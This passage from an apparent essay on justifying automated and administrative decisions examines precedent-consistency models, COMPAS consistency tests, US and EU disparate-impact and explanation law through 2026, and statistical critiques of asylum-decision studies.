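| a, m, l, c | Grant because of a and m | {a, m} > {l, c} | Yes |
| m, l | Refuse because of l | {l} > {m} | Yes |

The official must grant the claim that has the same factors as the earlier one. If there is also a contradictory document, the official may "distinguish" the earlier case (decline to follow it because of a relevant difference), but must base the refusal on that difference. Refusing the claim for late filing instead would be inconsistent even though the result is the same, so comparing results alone can't detect this fault.

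Granting the claim despite the document would imply {a, m} > {l, c}, so later officials could no longer refuse such claims because of a contradictory document. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) quotes Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon as observing that "simply following a precedent rule can lead to a change in the law". However, following a precedent in this way would not reverse the outcome of a claim that earlier cases had already settled.

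Horty also described a simpler result model, which ignores the stated reason. In this model, a precedent controls a new case only if the new case is at least as strong in every respect for the side that won the earlier one. If the earlier official had relied on the medical report alone, the reason model would rank the report above the late filing ({m} > {l}), so a later claimant with a report, a vague account and a late filing would have to win. In the result model, that claimant could lose, because the new claim lacks a detailed account. The difference between the models is a formal version of Schauer's point that a broad reason commits the person who gives it.

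The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* that an agency's earlier decisions don't bind it the way precedent binds a court, but that an official who departs from established practice has to explain why. An evaluator who finds that a new decision conflicts with an earlier one should therefore look for an explanation before calling the new decision unjustified.

### Testing consistency on real data

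Datasets rarely record the reason for each decision, so researchers usually test them with the result model. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) wrote software that does this and also handles dimensions, such as age or number of previous offences, which can favour a side to different degrees. If a 30-year-old with five previous offences counts as high risk, so must a 24-year-old with ten. The team measured consistency as the share of cases that no other case in the dataset contradicts.

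They tried the software on the records of 5,873 people whom COMPAS had assessed, with reoffending within two years as the outcome. Only 8% of the cases were consistent. A few unusual people caused most of the conflicts. For example, a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences reoffended, which implied that nearly 5,000 people with worse records should have reoffended too, but more than 2,000 of them did not.

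This low figure isn't evidence of unfairness, because reoffending is a person's own behaviour, and nobody has a duty to behave like earlier defendants. The team then kept only age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule based on those two facts, which made the data fully consistent. A consistency test therefore makes sense for decisions but not for the outcomes they are meant to predict.

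COMPAS's own outputs are a better target. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11,671 sets of risk scores with five facts about each person: age, age at first arrest, sex, previous offences and whether they had a partner. Consistency was between 0% and 14%, depending on the type of score and the method.

The researchers attribute the apparent inconsistencies to missing information. COMPAS also considers matters such as drug problems, which the public dataset leaves out. Suppose a 30-year-old with one previous offence gets a risk score of 5, while a 25-year-old with two gets a 4. The scores look inconsistent, but they may not be if the older person has a much more serious drug problem. An outsider who tests for consistency without the full file can easily conclude that a system is inconsistent when it isn't.

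COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each person, on a scale from 1 to 4. This recommendation depends mainly on the risk scores, which the dataset does include. When the researchers set the direction of each dimension by hand, 84% of the recommendations were consistent with the raw risk scores, and 100% were consistent with the 1-to-10 scores that COMPAS derives from them.

The rise should have been impossible, because converting raw scores into ten bands can make two people look equal but can't reverse their order, so it should never remove a conflict. The researchers found errors in the converted scores. One man's raw score of 0.14 had become a 7, while another's lower score of 0.11 had become an 8. They could not tell whether someone had converted the scores wrongly, used several scales or mixed up the records. Until the cause is known, neither 84% nor 100% is a reliable measure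 of COMPAS's consistency.

Still, this is the best evidence here that consistency tests are useful. Researchers had studied the dataset for years, often using only the converted scores, and van Woerkom and colleagues know of nobody who had noticed the problem. They found it without having to know the right score for any defendant.

### Choosing the factors

Correct decisions can look inconsistent if the cases are badly described. Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested 99,988 artificial claims under the fictional welfare law, all decided correctly. Consistency was 48.5% or 71.1%, depending on which statistical method they used to set the direction of each dimension.

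Distance from the hospital caused the most difficulty because it counts in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients. Sex and patient type caused similar trouble because they matter only in combination with age and distance. When the researchers removed distance, patient type and sex, and simplified the law to match, consistency rose to 100%. In another version, which kept only age, distance, patient type and sex, a single correct refusal made every correct grant look inconsistent.

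Asylum factors can interact in the same way. Late filing usually counts against a claimant, but if a psychiatrist reports that trauma has left the claimant unable to talk about what happened, the delay may support the claim. An evaluator who always counts late filing against the claimant would misjudge such a claim.

A yes-or-no factor also doesn't show how strongly the facts support it. One medical report may document scars that match a described method of torture, while another records only a headache. More elaborate models derive factors from more basic facts, but Bench-Capon objects that they don't allow for facts that establish a factor more or less strongly. In *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) defend their version against this criticism.

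The way officials assign the factors can also conceal unequal treatment. If they describe accounts from one group as "detailed" and similar accounts from another as "vague", every decision may still be consistent with the recorded factors. To detect this, an evaluator would have to read the original accounts, preferably without knowing each claimant's group.

### Conflicting and unjust precedents

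Real precedents often conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a small example in which a court rules for the plaintiff in one case, then for the defendant in a second case where the plaintiff's position is stronger. If the plaintiff's position in a third case falls between those two, the first precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and the second requires a ruling for the defendant. The factors can't settle this conflict. Lawyers would ask which court ranks higher and which ruling is more recent, so an evaluator needs that information too.

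The Supreme Court of Canada tolerates some disagreement as a consequence of letting officials decide independently, but warns that an agency may find it harder to justify decisions that merely prolong a disagreement. An outside evaluator needs access to many rulings at once to find such conflicts. Canada's main free legal database forbids bulk use, which led Wallace and Rehaag (2025), in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data*, to release more than 116,000 court decisions for this kind of work.

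When precedents leave a choice, consistency can make later results depend on how the first official decided. If the first claimant with a contradictory document loses because of it, later claimants with the same factors must lose too. If the first official had been more generous, they would all have won. Treating these claimants alike is better than deciding each claim at random, but it doesn't show that the first official was right.

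Decisions can also be consistently unjust, as Robodebt's were. Suppose an office always lets late filing outweigh a medical report. Its refusals would never conflict, but they could be unjust to torture survivors, who may file late because they find it hard to describe what happened. To detect this fault, an evaluator has to return to the interpretation and purpose of the law and ask whether late filing should count for so much. The reason model at least makes this question easier to raise, because it reduces all these refusals to the single preference {l} > {m}.

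## The case for letting a disparity trigger a demand for reasons

Few agencies could defend every rule they apply, and most critics couldn't read every file. Comparing results across groups takes much less work, but it can't show whether a gap is justified. An obvious compromise is to use results to decide where to ask for reasons, and then to judge the decision-maker by its answer. Suppose a benefits office grants 40 of 100 claims in one group and 20 of 100 in another because of an income limit. The office would then have to defend that limit.

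American and European discrimination law have worked roughly like this for decades. The claimant has to show the disparity, and then the employer or agency, which has the files, has to account for it.

### An American claim, step by step

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court applied it to a power company that required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the resulting doctrine, disparate impact, into the statute in 1991.

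A claim that reaches trial has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the rest of the US government:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
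3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would reduce the disparity.

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score applicants, and selects 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. A claimant shows that the gap comes from one input, unbroken employment, which fewer women have because more of them have taken time off to raise children. The company produces records showing that people with unbroken employment stay in the job longer. The claimant then shows that a trial shift predicts how long people stay just as well, costs no more, and would select 560 men and 500 women. If the company refuses to switch, it loses the case, even if nobody there meant to disadvantage women.

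Claimants can find it difficult to identify the practice that caused a disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were non-white, and most workers in its other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because the workers had to show which hiring practice had caused the imbalance. This is even harder when a model combines thousands of inputs, though the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a claimant challenge a whole process if its elements cannot be separated.

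In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar considers the term "disparate impact" misleading, because the impact is only "a trigger for a deeper inquiry" into the employer's reasons. Once a claimant has proved a disparity, its size no longer matters, and courts don't weigh the harm to workers against the benefit to the employer. Nachbar sees fairness in this area of law as a limit on activities that have another purpose, such as hiring good workers. An employer has to stay within the limit but doesn't have to make its hiring as fair as possible. A developer who trains a model to minimise a disparity, by contrast, is trying to make it as fair as possible.

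### What the four-fifths rule can show

American agencies have a rule of thumb for deciding when a disparity is large enough to matter. It began in California in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The evaluator divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and treats a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The warehouse company selects 60% of men and 40% of women, so its ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

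The same ratio can be strong or weak evidence, as these invented cases show:

| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Ratio | Result | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 1,000 | 0.67 | Fail | Chance is a very unlikely cause |
| 60% and 40% | 5 | 0.67 | Fail | One more selection would make the groups equal |
| 50% and 42% | 10,000 | 0.84 | Pass | The gap is 800 people, far too many for chance |
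| 99% and 96% | 1,000 | 0.97 | Pass | One group gets four times as many refusals |

The guidelines allow for some of this. They let agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and discount a larger gap if it is based on few people.

Failing the rule doesn't establish what caused the gap, whether anyone intended it, or whether the employer has a good justification. An employer that passes can still face a discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, so the final results favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that these results were no defence against a claim by Black candidates whom the exam had eliminated.

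Passing the ratio test also doesn't show whether the reasons were good. The hypothetical benefits office that refused 30 people without any basis in their files had equal approval rates, so it would pass with a ratio of 1.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

In European Union (EU) law, the equivalent of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. The EU's equality directives of 2000 cover seemingly neutral rules that put a group, such as people of a certain ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

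In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company. In a mainly Roma district, CHEZ had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for residents to read easily. Elsewhere they were below two metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent theft and tampering. The Court accepted that aim, but told the Bulgarian court to ask whether a less burdensome measure would work and, if none would, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim.

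The three American steps don't include that last question. If the warehouse company were in Europe, a court could reject its use of unbroken employment, even if no other method worked as well, on the ground that the gain in staff retention was too small to justify excluding so many women.

Claimants can also start a case more easily in Europe, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, partly because they don't have to identify which practice caused the disparity. European cases have focused on equal pay for women and have protected part-time workers, whom American courts left out of the doctrine. In race cases, American claimants can get evidence more easily, because the United States officially records race and ethnicity, while several European countries, including France, largely do not.

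### Models that nobody can explain

Everyone in the warehouse case knew which input caused the gap and had some idea why it might matter. With a machine-learning model, perhaps nobody knows either. Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, explore this problem through an invented court ruling, set in the animal city of the film *Zootopia*. The city's police department trains a model on its personnel files after deleting every officer's species, then hires applicants who score at least 120. The scores do predict an accepted measure of job performance. But the department now hires almost nobody except carnivores, and no one can say why the model works. These are four of the officers in its data:

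| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

Each officer's score is the average performance of their group. Higher scores go with better performance, but they contain no information beyond diet. If they were applicants, Bert would get a job and Charles would not, although Charles is the better officer. The model may be inferring species from other facts, such as home address, and treating every animal as an average member of its group.

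The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had argued that existing law would probably accept such a model because it predicts performance. A claimant would then have to offer a better alternative to a model that nobody understands. Grimmelmann and Westreich propose instead that an employer whose model produces a disparity must explain why the model's inputs relate to the work before it can use the model's accuracy as a defence. A police department could easily explain why running speed matters, but to justify using a taste for one pop song it would have to show, for instance, that fast music makes officers exercise more.

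Grimmelmann and Westreich put this burden on the employer because it has the data and chose the model. They want the rule to apply whatever the employer knew, since otherwise employers would have a reason not to look closely. They cite a 1997 precedent in which an American banking regulator said it would accept an input to a credit score if the input predicted repayment and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

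This seems right about who should bear the consequences when the explanation is unknown. A possible weakness is that people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any correlation, so courts would need evidence for the explanation too. The example of the four officers also suggests a test that needs no explanation, checking whether scores predict performance within each group. Here they don't, because Amy and Charles have the same score. But a model could pass that test and still depend partly on species, so the test couldn't replace an explanation.

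### What a refused person is entitled to know

Several laws require decision-makers to disclose something about how they reached a decision, whether or not there is a disparity. The laws differ in how close they come to requiring a justification.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, people can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, see a clear preference in the law for keeping humans involved. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case.

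The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

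A right to an explanation requires a firm to describe what it actually did, so a plausible story invented afterwards would not satisfy it. But the firm doesn't have to show that its principles are good ones. If frequent house moves lowered a customer's score, the customer can check the addresses on file, but this right doesn't oblige the firm to defend its choice to count moves.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act extends to decisions that people make based on a system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the main elements comes closer to a justification, since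 an official who refused a benefits claim because the claimant's income was too high would presumably have to give that reason. But Article 86 doesn't require the reason to be sound. Other law, such as benefits law, determines whether it is.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses like these. The proposal would not delay Article 86, but it would delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it would be doubtful whether anyone could rely on the article before those rules apply.

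American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, telling an applicant that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender must also name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The notice therefore explains the decision briefly but doesn't have to justify it. Grimmelmann and Westreich make a similar complaint about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires disclosure of the factors that lowered a credit score. They point out that a firm could comply by disclosing that the phase of the moon had lowered it.

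In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes combining short, plain letters giving reasons for decisions with published principles for the whole system and impartial review of contested decisions. The review matters most for justification, because a reviewer can reject a reason that is true but does not justify the decision. Abiri is concerned with whether people recognise a system's power as rightful, and an agency could gain some of that recognition with an empty sentence like the one that raised fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment.

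### The American position in December 2026

The US government has turned against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made enforcing it a low priority for federal agencies. That December the Justice Department moved to drop it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. In the office's view, they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to take race into account. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it interprets each step in the employer's favour:

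- The claimant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, not outside circumstances or the employer's other practices.
- The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Courts should presume that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job.
- The claimant's alternative must work equally well. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

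In the warehouse case, the company would win at the second step unless its preference for unbroken employment was irrational or arbitrary. Even if the case went further, a reasonable dispute over the cost of trial shifts would probably defeat the claim.

Changes to federal practice followed quickly. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. In October the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing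 the Uniform Guidelines themselves and that the White House is reviewing the proposal. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

The commission also wants to stop collecting the figures that reveal disparities. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the commissioners voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Opponents replied that the commission would lose an important way to find patterns of discrimination. Claimants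 could still obtain an employer's records through a lawsuit, but they would have less information when deciding whether to bring one.

None of this repeals the statute. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still sue. It also doesn't address age discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the commission and other agencies object that decades of Supreme Court decisions have treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies too heavily on a solo concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep testing for disparities and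 checking that their selection methods work.

### Objections to the trigger

The Office of Legal Counsel's main practical objection is that almost every job requirement disadvantages some group. If any disparity can lead to an expensive demand for reasons, employers may find it safer to adjust their results until no disparity remains. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because using them would have meant promoting no Black candidates. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

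Some researchers concluded from *Ricci* that the law might forbid correcting a biased model. Xiang and Raji note that other lawyers read the ruling more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, and people scored by a model usually haven't. Nachbar suggests treating a correction as two decisions, abandoning the old model and adopting a new one. The law treats these differently, which leaves a firm more freedom than *Ricci* might suggest. A firm could, for example, drop a model because of a disparity and then build another without setting a racial target.

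Critics who care more about reasons could object that the trigger misses too much. Robodebt's calculation would have been unlawful even if it had produced equal debts in every group. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal, an employer could hire people by their favourite song without ever having to explain it, as long as the results were balanced. A disparity is therefore a useful reason to demand a justification, but it should not be required before one can be demanded. Public bodies should owe reasons for their decisions even without a disparity, and a disparity should lead to a closer examination of those reasons.

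The other serious weakness is that courts may accept poor reasons. *Griggs* used several phrases for the required link to the job, some much stricter than others, and Nachbar finds that the Supreme Court has never settled on one. He argues that employers end up having to show only some relationship between the practice and better performance. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* cites an analysis of American cases that found the doctrine had little effect outside written hiring tests.

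Machine learning makes a lenient standard even weaker. A human manager who insists on a diploma may have no evidence that it matters, as in *Griggs*. But developers train a hiring model to predict performance, so any competent model's predictions will correlate somewhat with performance, including those of a model that has only learned to infer species. Treating disparate impact only as evidence of intent leaves another gap, because a model has no intentions and its buyer may not know how it works.

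If employers must meet a very demanding standard to justify a disparity, some will protect themselves by balancing their numbers across groups, but asking for reasons achieves little if almost any reason will do. The European proportionality test seems better than either extreme, since it lets a court accept a modest reason for a small disparity and require a stronger reason when the disparity is large. However, it also gives judges more discretion and employers less certainty about what they may do.

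An employer may prepare its justification only after someone complains, which is a problem even for a demanding court. The warehouse company may have bought its software because it was cheap, and looked for evidence about staff retention once the claim arrived. That evidence could be accurate and still have played no part in the company's choice. American courts have the same difficulty when lawyers must explain why they removed Black jurors.

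## What a disparity shows in asylum decisions

A disparity can be a good reason to demand a justification even if it doesn't prove that anyone decided wrongly. Asylum is where researchers have most closely studied what else a disparity can prove. The decision-makers there are human, and the best-known disparities are between judges. If one judge grants far more claims than a colleague in the same building, some applicants seem to lose because of which judge heard them.

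### The inference from unequal grant rates

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed American asylum decisions at four levels, including 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants and others approved up to 68%.

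A clerk assigns each asylum case at random, so Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors reasoned that judges in the same court should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. If the judges' grant rates still differ widely, the difference must come from the judges. But the rule of law requires officials to apply general standards, whatever their own attitudes. The researchers concluded that the most important moment in many cases is "the instant in which a clerk randomly assigns an application". They recommended better training and stronger appeals, but not quotas.

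Other lawyers disagreed about how strongly to respond to the disparities. Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, accepted that they undermine fairness. Stephen Legomsky, who wrote "Learning to Live with Unequal Justice", cautioned against drastic responses, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

When cases are randomly assigned, comparing judges gives stronger evidence than comparing groups of applicants, whose claims may differ. Equal grant rates across groups would also make little sense in asylum because, as Barale and colleagues point out, race, religion and nationality are among the legal grounds for protection. If one country imprisons members of a minority faith and another doesn't, officials should grant more claims from the first.

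*Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017) treats machine learning's ability to predict American judges' decisions as a further threat to justice. Barale and colleagues reply that a model can predict well from legally irrelevant facts even when the decisions are fair. For example, a hearing date might predict success because a war had just begun in the country many applicants came from.

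*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.54% of the variability in asylum decisions to partisanship. This is more troubling than an unexplained gap because a judge's politics isn't a valid reason to grant or refuse asylum. But a change of government can also change the rules and who applies, so even this figure doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong.

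### Three methods, three patterns

Barale and colleagues tested whether common machine-learning methods can distinguish unfair disparities from justified ones. They used the *AsyLex* corpus (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023), which contains 59,112 Canadian refugee documents from 1996 to 2022, collected from a public legal database. Most are appeal decisions. The corpus contains only published decisions, so its grant rates may differ from the national ones.

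The team first compared grant rates by year, city, judge and type of claimant. They then used an OpenAI model to represent the wording of each decision as a list of numbers, and sorted the decisions into two clusters of similar texts. Finally, they trained two models to predict whether each claim succeeded. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used facts that software had extracted from the documents, and a simple neural network used the full text.

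| Possible source of disparity | Comparing grant rates | Clustering texts | Predicting results from extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.5% in 2000, 40.1% in 2012 | No significant difference | Hearing date had the most influence |
| City | Ottawa 28.4 points below Winnipeg | No significant difference | Little influence |
| Claimant | Women 20.0%, minors 16.4%, LGBTQIA+ claimants 12.2%, all claimants 26.3% | Differences by citizenship only | 5.6% of total influence |
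| Judge | From 0% to 100% | Clusters partly matched judges | Weak predictor alone |
| Legal ground, such as religion | Judges cited different grounds | Partial match | Minor influence |

Claimants' success rates also differed between the clusters, at 7.2% of cases in one and 40.6% in the other. The first had more language about credibility, and the second had more about family ties and vulnerability.

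Barale and colleagues conclude that the methods often contradict each other and that none captures legal justification. The contradictions seem less damaging than the paper suggests, because the methods measure different things. Two cities can have very different grant rates even if the city adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the date and the judge. Some of the gaps also come from sparse data. The corpus has only 183 documents from 2000, and about 135 that record a hearing in Winnipeg.

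Their second conclusion is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the contradictions. None of the methods compares a stated reason with the law or the claimant's evidence, so none could show that a refusal was unjustified.

### Problems with the Canadian figures

Barale and colleagues write that their predictions were 93.8% accurate, but their results table lists that figure as an F1 score. F1 combines the share of actual grants that a model finds with the share of its predicted grants that are correct, and the team averaged it with the same score for refusals. The figure comes from a subset of 592 decisions by six judges, on which the model's accuracy was 77.0%. Always predicting refusal would have been correct 72.1% of the time, because 427 of those decisions were refusals.

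These are the random forest's scores on the full data, where always predicting refusal would be about 72.9% accurate:

| Information the model received | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's identity | 61.6 | 73.2% |
| Facts about the claimant | 76.7 | 73.0% |
| Places mentioned | 79.5 | 73.5% |
| Dates, city, judge and other circumstances | 80.7 | 73.4% |
| Claimant, places and documentary evidence | 80.9 | 73.9% |
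| Stated reasons | 82.1 | 74.1% |
| Everything | 89.8 | 79.1% |

The accuracy and F1 columns must come from different data or different calculations. When there are only two possible results, the average of the two F1 scores can never be higher than accuracy, yet here it usually is. Going by accuracy, no single set of facts did much better than always guessing refusal.

The table also complicates the claim that legal reasons contributed little to the predictions, because stated reasons predicted outcomes better than any other partial set of facts on the full data. The claim comes from a separate measure of how much each input helped the trees separate grants from refusals. The team totalled this measure by category, adding up eight inputs for the circumstances of the hearing but only three for legal reasoning. Measures of this kind also tend to favour inputs with many possible values, such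 as dates.

The extraction software was also less accurate on reasons than on dates. The *AsyLex* paper reports test F1 scores of 89.3 for dates, 69.9 for explanations and 50.0 for legal grounds. A judge may have relied on religious persecution in a case where the dataset records no ground. Legal reasons could look unimportant because the software often missed them.

The neural network's accuracy of 94.9% is probably even weaker evidence of how judges decide. The network was given documents that judges wrote after reaching a result, which they usually state in phrases such as "appeal is dismissed". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AsyLex* lists a separate file of such sentences alongside the raw text. A model given only those sentences classified them with 99.3% accuracy, and most of the cases' labels came from them. Barale and colleagues don't describe removing these sentences before training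 the network, so it may have learned to find the stated result in the text. Models given only cover-page details, such as the date and place, reached at most 74.8%, compared with 72.4% for always predicting refusal.

Subtler clues can also reveal a result. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) writes that the phrase France's Cour de cassation uses to introduce an appellant's argument depends on whether the appeal succeeds. Zambrano suspects that such clues explain why other researchers could predict the court's decisions with up to 98.6% accuracy.

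The team also compared recall, the share of successful claims that the model correctly predicted, across groups. The random forest's recall was 80.8% for women and 86.1% for men. Recall measures how well a model reproduces past decisions, not whether those decisions were fair. Suppose 100 women deserve protection, judges grant it to only ten, and the model predicts those ten grants. Its recall for women is 100%, even though 90 women were wrongly refused.

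### The opposite reading

Zambrano cites the same Canadian study as "compelling evidence for the existence of a judge variable", meaning that results depend on who decides. That may well be true, but three of the findings Zambrano relies on support it only weakly.

A model given only the judge's identity had the lowest F1 in the table, and its accuracy was 0.3 points above that of always predicting refusal, although Zambrano describes the judge's identity as the model's most powerful signal. On the six-judge subset, the full model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8, but its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.0%. Zambrano takes the rise in F1 as confirmation that the model had learned the judges' habits.

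LGBTQIA+ claimants did 54 points better before the three more generous judges in the subset than before the three stricter ones. However, Barale and colleagues had chosen three strict judges who refused every claim, so no group could have done worse before the generous judges. They also found that the strict judges heard more claims from minors and LGBTQIA+ people, which suggests that the cases weren't randomly assigned. The judges may have heard different kinds of cases, and if so, we can't tell how much of the gap was due to luck.

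Zambrano's own experiment is better evidence that judges differ. It used 18,937 rulings by appeal judges in France on where children should live after their parents separate. French law bans using judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their work, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words. A language model extracted facts from each case, such as what each parent had requested. Zambrano then trained a separate prediction model on the rulings of each of 13 judges, and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges.

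With random forests, all 13 individual models predicted their own judge's rulings better than the general model did. With each of two other techniques, nine of the 13 did. This suggests that judges weigh the same facts differently, but the judges mostly sat in different cities and may have seen different kinds of families. The patterns also weren't always specific to one judge. One judge's model scored 92.1 on a colleague's rulings, while the colleague's own model scored 84.7, though the test included 72 rulings.

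### Equal grant rates and actual agreement

Both readings treat grant rates or predictions as evidence of how judges would decide the same case. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, argue that researchers have confused disparity with agreement. Suppose two judges each consider the same 100 claims and grant 50:

| How their choices relate | Both grant | Only one grants | Both refuse | Agreement |
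|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose the same claims | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Their choices are unrelated | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| They choose opposite claims | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The judges' grant rates are identical in every row, so comparing the rates would not show that the judges in the last row disagree about every claimant. Researchers can't fill in such a table, because only one judge decides each claim.

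Grant rates do set limits, though. If the judges would grant shares p and q of the same claims, then:

|p + q − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

Two judges who each grant half of the same claims could agree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of them. The two Miami judges had grant rates of 5% and 88%, so if they had considered the same claims, they would have agreed on between 7% and 17% of them and disagreed on at least 83%. Auerbach and Sobel call it unwarranted to infer disagreement from disparities, even in a fully randomised experiment. Their claim is right when the grant rates are close, but too strong when they are far apart.

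A better objection to the Miami comparison is that the two judges were the extremes among 23 who had each heard at least 50 Colombian claims, so most pairs differed less. Random assignment also doesn't guarantee comparable caseloads. Some judges may hear more cases involving minors, and two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case.

### Comparing a judge with eligible colleagues

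To deal with these problems, Auerbach and Sobel compare each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same cases. For each case i that judge j heard, they estimate the chance that j would grant it, pᵢ(j), and the chance that an eligible alternate would, pᵢ(a). They then average the difference over the judge's N cases in two ways:

D₁(j) = (1/N) × Σ [pᵢ(j) − pᵢ(a)]

D₃(j) = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ(j) − pᵢ(a)|

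D₁ shows whether a judge is more generous than colleagues overall, and D₃ shows how large the differences are in either direction. If a judge is 20 percentage points more generous to Chinese applicants and 20 points less generous to an equal number of other applicants, D₁ is zero and D₃ is 0.2. D₃ doesn't measure disagreement, because two judges can be equally likely to grant a type of case and still choose different applicants.

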